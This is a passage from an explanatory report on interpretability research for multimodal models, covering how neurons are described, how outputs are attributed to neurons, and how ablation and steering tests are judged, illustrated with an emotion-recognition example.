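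This flexibility hasn't yet made MAIA more accurate. Oikarinen and colleagues tested descriptions of 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers. Crowd workers marked which images fitted each description, and the researchers measured the correlation between these marks and the neurons' activations, where 1 would be a perfect match. Linear explanations, limited to a single concept for this test, averaged 0.19, CLIP-Dissect 0.16, and MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect both about 0.12. Two of the researchers had invented the top two methods, but they had also worked on Describe-and-Dissect, which came last. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect scored lower, the researchers plausibly argue, because language models shown only the strongest examples write descriptions that are too specific to cover the weaker activations and that vary more in quality from neuron to neuron. Even 0.19 is low, so none of these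 short descriptions captures most of what a typical neuron in those layers does.

MAIA is also expensive. Describing 100 neurons cost about $65 for one classifier and $116 for the other, including repeat runs for neurons that got no description the first time. At 65 cents per neuron, describing all 530,432 neurons in the Qwen2.5-VL backbone would cost roughly $345,000.

### Text neurons

In the best-known work on text, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI set out in 2023 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes the method. The researchers gave GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron, along with the activations rescaled to run from 0 to 10, and asked it what the neuron was responding to. They then gave a second copy of GPT-4 only the resulting description and had it predict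 the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The closer the predictions were to the actual activations, the higher the description's score.

Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (0.3%) scored 0.8 or more. A score may be low because the description is bad, because the neuron is polysemantic, or because GPT-4 is poor at predicting activations even from a good description. Feldhus and Kopf add that language models often produce overly broad summaries, and that changing the prompt can change the description. Researchers have nevertheless adopted the approach widely. In 2024, Choi and colleagues applied it to the neurons of Llama-3.1 8B with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, and others have used it to label the features of sparse autoencoders.

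### Why sounds are harder to name

Sounds in a recording are harder to annotate than objects in a photo because they add together instead of hiding one another. When a dog in a photo hides part of a sofa, almost every pixel still belongs to one object, so an annotator can outline the dog. A voice, a passing car and an echo can all occupy the same 10 milliseconds and the same frequency band, so an annotator can't outline just one of them.

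The vocabulary for sound is also smaller. Most people name a sound by its source ("a bell", "a cough") and have few words for its qualities. Pitch is continuous, but "high-pitched" covers both a child's voice and a smoke alarm, whose frequencies differ roughly tenfold. Timbre, the quality that makes a flute and a violin sound different on the same note, is even harder to describe because the usual words for it ("warm", "harsh", "nasal") are loose metaphors. This is a particular problem for emotion recognition. Angry and calm speech come from the same source and may contain the same words, so they differ mostly in the qualities that are hard to name.

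Wu, Lin and Weng (2024), in *AND*, which is short for Audio Network Dissection, get around the problem by turning the sounds into text first. Their method has five steps:

1. SALMONN, a language model that accepts audio, writes a detailed caption for every clip in the probing dataset.
2. The researchers find the five clips that activate a neuron most and the five that activate it least.
3. Llama 2, a text-only language model, summarises what the five captions in each group have in common.
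4. The method deletes any point in the high-activation summary that closely resembles one in the low-activation summary. If both groups have "no background noise", for example, that tells the reader nothing about the neuron.
5. What remains is the description, from which the method can also extract single words such as "loud".

The method can also choose a label from a fixed list. It works like CLIP-Dissect, but compares each label with the captions instead of the sounds. Wu and colleagues tested this on the output neurons of three sound classifiers, where the right label is known because each output neuron stands for one class. The captions gave the right label for 100%, 76% and 58% of the neurons, compared with 96%, 74% and 46% for a model that matched labels to the audio directly. These figures depend on the similarity measure. On the first classifier, the caption method's accuracy ranged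 from 2% to 100% across the five measures they tried, and they reported the best. The measure can't be chosen this way for hidden neurons, because their right labels aren't known.

Wu and colleagues had to rely on human judgement for hidden neurons. A small trial with crowd workers failed, probably because people found it too hard to describe what a handful of sounds had in common, so the researchers rated the neuron descriptions themselves. Their ratings averaged 3.5 out of 5 for 120 neurons in one of the classifiers. This is weak evidence because they were rating their own system, though they published the ratings and the clips.

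In one example of what tends to go wrong, the five strongest clips for a neuron were church bells, an alarm clock, a creaking door and two of people clapping. The description mentioned that all the clips were high-quality sound recordings, that several grew louder, and that they could be useful in video games. It also mentioned a croaking frog, which was probably the door. The single-label versions were "steam rushing" and "bell-ringers crucifying". A listener might suspect that the neuron responds to a sudden sharp onset or a certain band of frequencies, but a summary of the captions can't recover this because the captions don't include it.

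The word "loud" appears in the descriptions of 22,612 of that classifier's 55,346 neurons, or about 41%. Wu and colleagues checked the waveforms and found that the clips behind those descriptions were louder than average. The clips behind "high-pitched" descriptions had somewhat higher frequencies, though the difference was smaller. So the descriptions carry some acoustic information. But "loud" applies to too many neurons to distinguish between them, and telling a speaker that their emotion rating depended on "loud" neurons would leave out most of what they would want to know.

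### Describing neurons in a vision-language model

The networks in the previous parts each handled one kind of input, but a neuron's description in a vision-language backbone has to cover both images and words. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* for LLaVA 1.5, an open model that joins a CLIP image encoder to a language model with 352,256 feed-forward neurons.

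The probing dataset contained 23,000 everyday photos, each with a detailed description. Each neuron was classified using the 50 photo-and-text pairs that activated it most, with activations rescaled to run from 0 to 10. A pair counted as visually active if more than four image positions exceeded 2, and textually active if more than two words exceeded 3. If 30 of a neuron's 50 pairs were active only in the image, 15 in both and 5 in neither, the neuron was 60% visual, 30% multimodal and 10% unknown.

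They applied the same rule to InternVL 2.5, another open model, which has 458,752 neurons. The table gives the share of neurons that were more than 80% of one type, and the average score of their descriptions.

| Type | LLaVA 1.5: share | LLaVA 1.5: score | InternVL 2.5: share | InternVL 2.5: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% | 0.160 | 8.6% | 0.148 |
| Text | 14.2% | 0.240 | 5.6% | 0.194 |
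| Multimodal | 5.5% | 0.235 | 3.5% | 0.185 |
| Unknown | 5.7% | – | 12.8% | – |

Roughly 70% of the neurons in both models did not clearly belong to any type. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and "multimodal" means only that a neuron was active on both the image and the text of the same pair. In the examples Xu and colleagues examined, the image and text content that activated a neuron usually matched. For example, one neuron was active on pictures of doughnuts and on the word "doughnuts". But they also show a multimodal neuron that responds to both doughnuts and carrots.

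To get a description, the researchers gave GPT-4o five of the neuron's strongest pairs. GPT-4o can't read LLaVA's internal image vectors, so they covered the parts of each photo where the neuron was inactive. This helped a good deal. From five unaltered photos of rooms, GPT-4o described a neuron as responding to "things related to indoor settings or rooms". With the inactive parts covered, it answered "things related to lamps".

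The scores come from a simulation like that of Bills and colleagues. For text, GPT-4o read the description and predicted an activation for every word. GPT-4o was poor at locating objects in images, so for images the simulation used Grounded SAM 2, a model that finds the region of an image that matches a phrase. Given "lamps", Grounded SAM 2 marked the lamps in a new photo, and the simulation set the activation to 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside. The score is the correlation between the simulated and the real activations.

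The average scores don't support Xu and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from their illustrations, that the descriptions are accurate. The six visual examples in one of their figures score between 0.31 and 0.66, while the average for visual neurons is 0.16. That average covers only 800 neurons that were clearly visual, so the 70% of neurons whose type was undecided may well score lower. Some of the shortfall comes from the simulation, because a map of ones and zeros can't match activations that vary smoothly. Showing GPT-4o random examples instead of the strongest ones lowered the average for visual neurons only slightly, to 0.14.

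Xu and colleagues recorded the output of the activation function and set negative values to zero. LLaVA's backbone uses SwiGLU, so their method, read literally, measured only the gate term, Swish(g · x), and left out the factor u · x, which largely determines the sign of the neuron's activation. A single description could then cover inputs on which the neuron has opposite effects.

### Testing a description before accepting it

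Most of these methods check a description only after it is finished, if at all, and a bad score doesn't change it. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds the check into the procedure. The paper covers image classifiers, not models with a language backbone.

They first discard neurons that may have no clear function. For each neuron, they divide the 99th percentile of its activations by the median. A high ratio means a few images activate the neuron far more than a typical image does. If the ratio is low, even the top images may be little more than noise. For the remaining neurons, they take the 20 strongest images, crop them to the most active region, and group similar crops. They then use CLIP to pick two concepts for each group, so a neuron with several functions can have several descriptions. For N, human mouths and dogs' muzzles would probably fall into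 separate groups.

The researchers then test each candidate description by using an image generator to produce new images of the concept and measuring how often those images strongly activate the neuron. One neuron in their study had two candidate descriptions, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". It activated strongly for 26% of the beard images and 98% of the coat images, so they rejected the first description.

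In one classifier, the concepts that this method produced activated their neurons 86% of the time on average, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect and 45% for Network Dissection. But the method removes concepts that fail this test, so it was bound to do well on it. In the classifier's final layer, where the correct labels are known, its labels were about as close to them as CLIP-Dissect's. The test also doesn't catch labels that are too narrow. If a neuron responds to every dog, images of poodles will activate it nearly every time, and "poodle" will pass. To rule that out, one would also have to generate images of other dogs and check whether they activate the neuron too.

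### How the probing dataset limits what can be found

A description can only mention what was in the probing dataset. The rows below show how much the choice of dataset affects the description. They all use Neuron N, and only the images change.

| Probing dataset | Strongest inputs | Likely description |
|---|---|---|
| Staff portraits | Broad smiles | "Smiling people" |
| Portraits with many expressions | Grins, shouts, grimaces | "Bared teeth" |
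| Portraits and animals | The same, plus snarling dogs | "Bared teeth in people and animals" |
| Chest X-rays | Images with slightly higher activations than the rest | Possibly "ribs" |

The difference between the first two rows is serious for an emotion recognition tool. If the company that built it used staff portraits, it could honestly report that a "smiling people" neuron contributed to the rating "happy", even though the same neuron would be just as active on the face of someone in pain. The X-ray row shows another hazard. Every dataset has a top 20 images for a neuron, even when the neuron responds to nothing in the dataset, and a language model asked what those images have in common will usually come up with something. The ratio that Ji and colleagues compute partly guards against this.

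Published studies have the same limits. Bau and colleagues state that a neuron will score badly if it matches a concept that Broden lacks, even if a person would recognise the concept at once. Oikarinen and colleagues found that methods based on Broden did poorly on classifiers that distinguish many animal species, probably because Broden has no labels for the species. The 50 classes in Wu and colleagues' dataset are sounds such as clapping, snoring and breaking glass, which can't reveal a neuron for a trembling voice. Xu and colleagues' 23,000 everyday photos would also be unsuitable for describing how LLaVA's neurons respond to a mammogram.

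A bigger and more varied dataset helps, but rare inputs are easy to miss, and they may be the important ones for a medical or police system. MAIA and Ji et al. extend the range of inputs further by generating images on demand. However, an image generator is unreliable for subjects that are rare in its own training data. If it draws a rare skin condition badly, a correct description of the neuron for that condition will fail the test.

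## How is an output traced to particular neurons?

A label such as "bared teeth" describes what activates a neuron, but not whether the neuron contributed to a given answer. To find the neurons responsible for an answer, researchers usually estimate every neuron's contribution at once with an attribution score, then deactivate only the neurons that score highest. They do this because testing every neuron separately would take too long. Suppose Qwen2.5-Omni answers "Angry" to a four-second recording. Its backbone has about 530,000 neurons, so switching off each one in turn and rerunning the model would take nearly 15 hours at ten runs a second.

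### Activation times match

The simplest score follows from the way a model picks a word. A token's score, or logit, is the inner product of the final running vector and a fixed output vector for that token. Because the running vector is a sum, the logit is a sum too, and one neuron's share of it is:

direct score = a × (w · u)

Here *a* is still the neuron's activation and *w* its write vector, but *u* is now the token's output vector. The term w · u measures how well the write vector matches the token and is the same for every input.

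For example, two neurons in the last layer can contribute different amounts to the token "Angry". Neuron A has an activation of 4 and a match of 0.5, so it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. Neuron B has an activation of 10 and a match of 0.05, so it contributes 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. B is more than twice as active as A but contributes only a quarter as much, because its write vector barely matches "Angry". A neuron with an activation of 4 and a match of −0.5 would contribute −2.0 and make "Angry" less likely.

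Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, applied this score to LLaVA and to InstructBLIP, another model that answers questions about images. For each noun in a caption, they ranked all neurons by their direct scores at the position where the model was about to generate it. They left out other kinds of words because a photo often can't account for them. If a noun had several tokens, they scored only the first, which can be a fragment that many unrelated words share. Across 1,000 photos, the top neurons were mostly in the higher layers.

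The direct scores don't add up to the whole logit, because the attention blocks and the starting vector also contribute, and most models rescale the running vector just before the last step. Pan and colleagues leave out the attention blocks. This is a serious omission for questions about images or sounds, because information from the image or audio positions can reach the position of the answer only through attention. A neuron that responds to shouting in the third second of the recording does so at an audio position, so its activation there has no direct score, however much the answer depends on it.

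### Effects through later layers

The direct score also leaves out a neuron's effect on neurons in later layers. Suppose neuron C, in layer 10, has an activation of 3 and a match of 0 with "Angry", so its direct score is 0. But neuron D, in layer 20, is sensitive to the direction of C's write vector, and each unit of C's activation adds 0.5 to D's. D has an activation of 2 and a match of 0.8, so its direct score is 1.6. If a researcher sets C's activation to zero, D's activation falls to 0.5, its direct score falls to 0.4, and the logit of "Angry" drops by 1.2.

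C might be the neuron that responds to a raised voice, while D promotes "Angry" whenever earlier neurons activate it. An explanation based on direct scores would then omit C, the more informative neuron.

Gradients solve part of this problem. The gradient ∂y/∂a is the rate at which the logit *y* changes when the activation *a* changes slightly, counting every route through later layers. Multiplying the two gives a second score:

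gradient score = a × ∂y/∂a

For C, the gradient is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the score is 1.2. A and B are in the last layer, where a neuron can affect the output only directly, so their gradients equal their matches and the two scores are equal for each of them.

| Neuron | Activation | Match | Direct score | Gradient | Gradient score | Drop in logit if deactivated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (last layer) | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
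| B (last layer) | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C (layer 10) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| D (layer 20) | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The direct scores add up to 4.1, which is what the four neurons together contribute to the logit. The gradient scores add up to 5.3, because 1.2 of D's contribution also counts as C's. Anyone who presented gradient scores to a caller as percentages of the decision would be counting some influences twice. (Researchers who want the route itself, from C to D to the answer, draw attribution graphs, usually with sparse-autoencoder features in place of neurons.)

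Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, used a gradient score to find neurons that turn image content into words. Their model connected BEIT, an image encoder trained without text, to GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. Only the single linear adapter between them was trained on images and captions together.

The researchers first checked whether the adapter already translated the images into words. It didn't seem to, since the words nearest to the adapter's vectors fitted the photos no better than the words nearest to random vectors (19.17 against 19.22 on CLIPScore, which measures how well a text fits an image). The translation therefore had to happen inside GPT-J.

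For each photo, the researchers took the first noun of the model's caption and computed every neuron's score for it by multiplying the gradient by the neuron's value just before the non-linear function. One backward pass scores all the neurons. They kept the top 100 and multiplied each one's write vector by GPT-J's output matrix to find the ten tokens it promoted most. About half of these neurons gave readable lists of English words. One neuron in layer 14, active on horses in photos, promoted "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden".

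The lists from readable neurons had an average CLIPScore of 23.43, almost as high as the 23.62 for the model's own captions. Lists from neurons paired with the wrong photos still scored 21.74, so much of the score does not depend on the particular photo. The comparison is still fairly good evidence because the ranking did not use the write vectors separately. A ranking by direct score, by contrast, favours neurons whose write vectors match the output word, so their lists can be expected to contain that word.

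### When the gradient is misleading

A gradient describes the effect of a small change in a neuron's activation, but switching the neuron off can be a large change. For example, a neuron might make "Angry" more likely by suppressing a later "calm" neuron. Each unit of its activation adds 0.5 to the lead of "Angry" over "Calm" until, at an activation of 2, the "calm" neuron reaches zero and can fall no further. If the activation is 4, a small change has no effect, so the gradient and the gradient score are both 0. Yet switching the neuron off would reduce the lead by 1.0.

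Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient over the whole way from zero to the actual activation:

integrated score = a × ∫₀¹ g(αa) dα

The term g(αa) is the gradient when the activation is at a fraction α of its actual value. In the example, the gradient is 0.5 as α goes from 0 to 0.5, and 0 as α goes from 0.5 to 1. The average gradient is 0.25, and 4 × 0.25 = 1.0, the right answer.

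In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over, say, 20 steps, which takes about 20 times as long as computing a single gradient. This is pointless for one neuron alone, since the result is just the effect of deactivating it. The method saves time when researchers scale all the neurons in a layer together, because each step then gives a gradient for every neuron. The scores add up to the effect of deactivating the whole layer, but an individual neuron's score is no longer exactly the effect of deactivating that neuron alone.

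### Choosing neurons by how active they are

Some researchers ignore the output word and rank neurons by their activations on a certain kind of input. Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *MINER*, did this for images, video, sound and text. MINER first sorts the tokens in each input by modality, and then computes five statistics for each neuron over the tokens of one modality:

- probability: the share of tokens on which the activation is above zero
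- mean: the sum of the activations divided by the number of tokens
- maximum: the largest activation
- two weighted means, in which tokens count for more if they exchange more attention with others

Ranking neurons by activation probability, mean or maximum can give very different results. Suppose a recording has six audio vectors. One neuron has an activation of 0.1 on all of them, and another has 0 on five and 6 on the last. The first ranks higher by probability (100% against 17%), but the second ranks higher by mean (1.0 against 0.1) and by maximum (6 against 0.1). If the last vector contains the shout, the second neuron is probably the one to look at.

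Huang and colleagues selected 2% of the neurons in Qwen2-VL and in Qwen2-Audio and set them to zero. Qwen2-VL's average score over four tests fell from 0.56 to 0.24, and Qwen2-Audio's average over three tests fell from 0.69 to 0.31. Setting a random 2% to zero had almost no effect. But the reported drops are the largest from 15 attempts on Qwen2-VL and 7 on Qwen2-Audio, each using a different combination of datasets to choose the neurons. The other 14 attempts on Qwen2-VL left its average between 0.25 and 0.51.

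The choice of statistic mattered even more. On one test, deactivating random neurons left the score at 0.89 or 0.90, and deactivating neurons chosen by probability alone had hardly more effect, leaving it at 0.88 or 0.89. Choosing neurons by an equal mix of mean and maximum lowered the score to between 0.81 and 0.83 under three selection rules that limited how many neurons could come from each layer or modality, and to 0.17 under a rule with no such limits. The size of that drop suggests that most of it comes from deactivating a small number of extremely active neurons.

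The chosen neurons were also probably not specific to one modality. Qwen2-Audio normally scores 0.40 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in plain text. Deactivating any set of the chosen neurons reduced this to 0.00 or 0.01, even when the set was chosen using only recordings of speech or of sounds such as coughing. Guessing among four options would score about 0.25, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers. The score fell partly because each set combined neurons for sound with neurons for the text of the instructions and for special marker tokens.

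### Combining a direct score with raw activation

*Towards Neuron Attributions in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Fang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) presents NAM, a method for models that can reply with pictures as well as text. For words, NAM uses the direct score but counts each neuron only towards the word it promotes most.

A picture has no output token, so NAM needs a substitute for the vector *u*. If the model has drawn a dog on a lawn, a segmentation model first marks the dog so the lawn doesn't affect the result. A second tool then estimates how much each number in the backbone's final running vector affected the marked region. These estimates form a vector *r*, and the neuron's score for the dog is a × (w · r).

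Fang and colleagues knew that a direct score leaves out effects through later layers. They wanted to avoid gradients because of the computation, so they treated a high activation as a sign that a neuron might have indirect effects. NAM turns the direct scores and the activations into shares and takes the larger share for each neuron:

combined score = max( eˢ / Σeˢ , eᵃ / Σeᵃ )

The sums run over all the neurons in the model, and *s* is the direct score.

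This can undo the advantage of the direct score. If A and B were the only neurons, A's shares would be 0.82 by direct score and 0.002 by activation, and B's would be 0.18 and 0.998. B would rank first, although it contributes a quarter as much as A to "Angry" and has no indirect effects because it is in the last layer. Shares are much smaller in a real model, but a very active neuron can still rank above a more relevant one.

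Most of the experiments used GILL, a model that produces text and images, and compared NAM with six other scores. The researchers identified the words that each method's top neurons promote and measured how well those words fitted the generated image. NAM scored 0.637, compared with 0.624 for the direct score, 0.594 for activation alone and 0.422 for gradient times activation. Each figure has a spread of about 0.05, so NAM's lead over its components, the direct score and activation, is too small to mean much. The top neurons NAM found for a word and for a picture of the same thing only partly overlapped.

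The poor result for gradients is weaker evidence against them than it seems. When GILL generated text about a girl riding a horse, the top neuron by gradient promoted "dog", "shark", "cat" and "bird", while NAM's promoted "horses". Judging neurons only by the words they promote favours those that act directly on the output. Neuron C, which matters through its effect on D, would fail this test.

### Words of several tokens, and groups of neurons

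All the direct scores above deal with one neuron and one token at a time, but a concept such as "a nervous voice" involves several words and presumably many neurons. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, model the relationship between neurons and concepts with fuzzy sets, in which membership is a matter of degree from 0 to 1. A neuron could have a membership of 0.8 in "nervousness" and 0.3 in "excitement", which suits neurons that respond to more than one thing. The researchers report that adjusting activations according to the sets improved answers to questions about images, but a membership of 0.8 would still need a separate test before anyone could cite it as a reason for a decision.

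Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, average the output vectors of all the tokens in the correct answer, which gives a single vector for an answer of any length. For captions, rarer words count for more. They also bring attention back into the score. An attention block consists of several heads, each of which moves its own selection of information between positions. Their method, HONES, looks for neurons that depend on the heads a task needs:

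1. It disables one head at a time, by replacing its output with the average output of the other heads in the layer, and measures how much worse the model does at the task. It keeps the 30 most important heads in LLaVA-1.5 and the 25 most important in Qwen2.5-VL.
2. It computes every neuron's direct score for the correct answer.
3. It disables each important head again and records how far each neuron's direct score falls. Increases count as zero.
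4. The neuron's final score is the average fall over many examples, weighted by the importance of the heads.

Suppose two heads matter, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Neuron A's direct score falls from 2.0 to 0.6 when the first head is removed and to 1.8 when the second is removed, so its final score is 0.75 × 1.4 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 1.10. Neuron B promotes "Angry" on nearly every recording. Its direct score is 2.5 and falls only when the second head is removed, to 2.4, so its final score is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. Neuron B contributes more to the logit, but an investigator can learn almost nothing from it about this caller's voice.

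Wang, Hu and Jiang used 7,000 photos to rank neurons, then tested the ranking on 3,000 other photos by switching off the top 1% (about 5,300 neurons in Qwen2.5-VL). The table shows the relative loss of accuracy in answering questions about images.

| Ranking method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| HONES | 27.3% | 36.5% |
| A gradient-based method | 20.8% | 24.5% |
| Mean activation | 6.8% | 22.1% |
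| HONES without the heads | 10.2% | 11.0% |
| Direct score | 7.4% | 9.8% |
| Random neurons | 0.9% | 2.5% |

Here gradients beat the direct score by a wide margin, the reverse of what Fang and colleagues found. The models differ, but the main reason is probably that the tests differ. The direct score finds neurons that promote words that look right, while gradients find neurons whose removal changes the result. The second kind matters more for an explanation that has to reflect what the model did. Unlike mean activation, HONES uses the correct answers and the measured effect of each head, which gives it an advantage.

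The score also affects where researchers find "the" important neurons.

| Study | Score | Where most top neurons were |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Direct, at the answer position | Higher layers |
| Schwettmann and colleagues | Gradient, at the image positions | Layers 5 to 10 of 28 |
| Fang and colleagues | Direct or activation, whichever share is larger | Middle and higher layers |
| Huang and colleagues | Activation statistics | Lower layers |
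| Wang, Hu and Jiang | Direct, conditional on heads | Layers 10 to 20 and above 25 |

Some of the variation comes from the models, and some comes from the choice of score. A direct score at the answer position necessarily favours later layers, because the early layers have not yet moved the image information there. A statement such as "the model recognises emotion in layer 22" is therefore incomplete without the score used.

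### Testing a score by switching neurons off

Every score is an estimate, which researchers usually test by deactivating neurons. If the scores are accurate, deactivating the top-scoring neurons should disrupt the output in question far more than deactivating others. Schwettmann and colleagues deactivated up to 6,400 of GPT-J's neurons (about 1.4%) in order of score, and the probability of the caption's noun fell by 80% on average. It barely changed when they deactivated the same number of random neurons in the same layers.

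The minimum control is a random set of the same number of neurons, to test whether any damage of that size would have the same effect. The set should come from the same layers, because some layers may be more fragile than others. This control is easy to beat because most neurons are nearly inactive on a given input, so setting a random few thousand to zero changes very little. Neurons as active as the chosen ones make a harder comparison. In Qwen2.5-VL, setting the neurons with the highest mean activation to zero reduced accuracy by 22.1%, more than half the effect of HONES, even though they were selected without reference to the question or the answer.

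Another control is to test the model on unrelated tasks. If a set of neurons serves emotion recognition, the model should still transcribe speech without those neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* gives one of the most thorough examples, though only for text. It covers 46 tasks in four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning) and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

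Each task in that study consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A neuron's score is the difference in its activation between the two problems times the gradient of the difference between the two answers' logits. A neuron that is equally active on both problems scores zero, which excludes neurons that respond to numbers in general. For the voice tool, a pair could be two recordings of the same actor saying the same sentence, one angry and one calm.

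The researchers then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from the other problem in the pair, and tested the model on every other task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. The separation was much clearer for some domains than for others. Changing the language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks in other domains. For social reasoning, the closest of the four domains to emotion recognition, the drops were 7.9 and 2.0 points.

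HONES did less well at isolating effects specific to one task. Neurons that ranked highly for several tasks usually caused more damage than those that ranked highly for only one. Wang, Hu and Jiang interpret this as a hub that supports many tasks. They may be right, but the result also means that much of the damage on any one task isn't specific to that task.

### The choice of replacement value

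Deactivating a neuron may also cause damage because it puts the model into a state it never normally reaches. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 4.5 and 5.5. The later layers adapted to the baseline of 5 during training, and only the variation around it carries information about the input. Setting the activation to zero removes both. The model's output may then degrade severely because the baseline is missing, even if the variation never affected the output. Replacing the activation with its average of 5 removes only the variation.

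Wang, Hu and Jiang give this as their reason for replacing a head's output with an average instead of zero, which they expect to cause more such artefacts. Averages may still cause some, because it's possible that no real input puts thousands of neurons at their averages at the same time. Using activations from another real input, as in the paired problems, keeps each neuron within its normal range, but a mixture of two inputs is still somewhat artificial.

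Evidence is mixed on how much the choice of replacement value matters. Huang and colleagues found that setting their chosen neurons to −0.1 hurt performance more than setting them to 0. They take this as a further sign of the neurons' importance, since setting random neurons below zero caused no harm. But it also shows that the measured importance depends on an arbitrary number. The results for the 46 text tasks, however, were similar whether the researchers used borrowed activations, averages or zeros. An effect that appears with all three replacements is unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them. Studies that report only zero replacement don't show whether their results depend on that choice.

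### Five neurons that stop a model from answering

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, looked for the smallest set of neurons whose loss would make a model useless. They scored each neuron by multiplying the size of its activation by the size of its gradient raised to a power between 0 and 1, then averaging the result over many images. The power was 1 for InstructBLIP and 0 for LLaVA-1.5, which removes the gradient, so LLaVA-1.5's neurons were ranked by activation size alone. They used 300 images in each of ten categories, such as dogs, sofas and trains, and asked the model to describe the object. They then switched off neurons, starting with the highest-scoring, until the output collapsed.

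LLaVA-1.5 collapsed after just five of its 352,256 neurons were disabled. The same five neurons caused the collapse for all ten categories, three of them in layer 1 and two in layer 30, counting from zero. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the model finds a text, rose from between 2 and 3 to between 7,000 and 10,000, and the model's outputs were empty or meaningless repetition. InstructBLIP collapsed only after many more neurons were disabled, from 1,200 for cars to 10,600 for trains. Disabling random sets of the same size had a negligible effect in both models.

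The researchers' headline figure for LLaVA-1.5 is four, which comes from masking the output of the feed-forward block. Each unit of that output is one of the 4,096 numbers that the block adds to the running vector, and is a sum over all the neurons in the layer rather than a single neuron. The figure for neurons in the usual sense is five.

Lu and colleagues had to switch off 17% to 30% of the units in LLaVA-1.5's image encoder before the model's descriptions stopped matching the images. Perplexity then only doubled or quadrupled in most cases, so the model still wrote fluently but about the wrong things. By contrast, switching off the five backbone neurons made the model fail even on questions without an image.

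The five neurons do not specifically represent dogs. Removing them also impairs the model on other categories and on text-only questions, which shows that the model needs them for its general operation. A researcher who tested only dog photos, with only random neurons as a control, would have missed this. They would have found a tiny set of neurons whose removal destroys the model's ability to recognise dogs, while removing random neurons has no effect. That evidence would look stronger than almost any result in this literature.

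It isn't clear what the five neurons do. The ranking for LLaVA-1.5 used only activation size, so they are among the most active in the model, and removing them must shift the running vector a long way. The neurons may supply a near-constant value that every later computation relies on. Lu and colleagues didn't test average replacement, which would help to settle this. They caution that five may not be the minimum, and that they studied only models with 7 billion parameters.

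Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss neurons that do represent the concept. If two neurons carry the same information and either is sufficient, switching off only one changes nothing. So testing whether a neuron is necessary doesn't establish whether it represents the concept.

### Steering

Steering avoids some of these problems because researchers predict which way the output will move. Almost any damage can lower a model's accuracy at naming emotions, but far fewer interventions will change "Calm" to "Angry" on demand while leaving the transcript of the recording intact.

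Wang, Hu and Jiang froze LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL and trained only a multiplier for each chosen neuron, penalizing predictions that moved far from the original ones. Accuracy on image questions rose from 65.2% to 67.3% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 67.5% to 69.1% in Qwen2.5-VL. Multipliers for random neurons raised it by only 0.1 points in each model. The best single multiplier for all the chosen neurons gave 66.6% and 68.0%, so the neurons apparently need different adjustments. The gains are small, but damage to the model can't explain them, and neither can the extra training alone, since random neurons gained so little from it. The results establish that the chosen neurons are useful for adjusting performance on the task, but not what each neuron responds to.

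Pan and colleagues also change the write vectors, searching for the smallest change that makes a neuron promote one chosen word over another, such as "cat" over "dog". They suggest that developers could use this method to keep forbidden terms out of captions.

Steering also has weaknesses. If a neuron has a high direct score, some of the effect follows automatically from its write vector. For example, if A's match with "Angry" is 0.5, raising its activation by 2 adds 1.0 to the logit, regardless of what A responds to in the recording. Stronger evidence would be a change that the write vector doesn't guarantee, such as the model describing the caller as "furious" or advising the claims handler to calm her down. Steering can also push activations beyond their normal range. If A never exceeds 6 on real recordings, the model's behavior with A set to 40 is poor evidence of how it processes any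 actual caller.

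## Do images, sound and text activate the same neurons?

In the models tested, a minority of the neurons that respond most to an angry voice also respond to an angry face or to the sentence "The speaker feels angry". Switching off neurons found in one modality also tends to damage recognition in another. But when researchers list the neurons that respond most in each modality, most of the neurons on any two lists differ, partly because the lists are unstable. An explanation of a neuron based on photos is therefore useful for recordings only if the neuron has the same function in both.

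### CLIP's neurons for people and things

In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that single neurons in CLIP responded to the same subject in very different pictures. The best-known example responded to photos of spiders, drawings of the comic-book hero Spider-Man, and a picture of the written word "spider". Lin and colleagues credit this work with coining the term "multimodal neuron".

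The same property made CLIP easy to fool. When the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. When they drew dollar signs over a photo of a poodle, CLIP classified it as a piggy bank. The written word or symbol activates neurons that also respond to the object itself, so the later layers can't reliably distinguish a labelled apple from a real iPod.

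However, all of these inputs were images. The neurons are in CLIP's image encoder, not its text encoder, so even the word "spider" reached them as pixels. Goh and colleagues showed that a neuron can respond to both pictures of things and pictures of words, but not that it responds to typed text or sound. A model like Qwen2.5-Omni allows a stricter test because its backbone uses the same neurons for images, recordings and text.

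### Finding emotion neurons in speech

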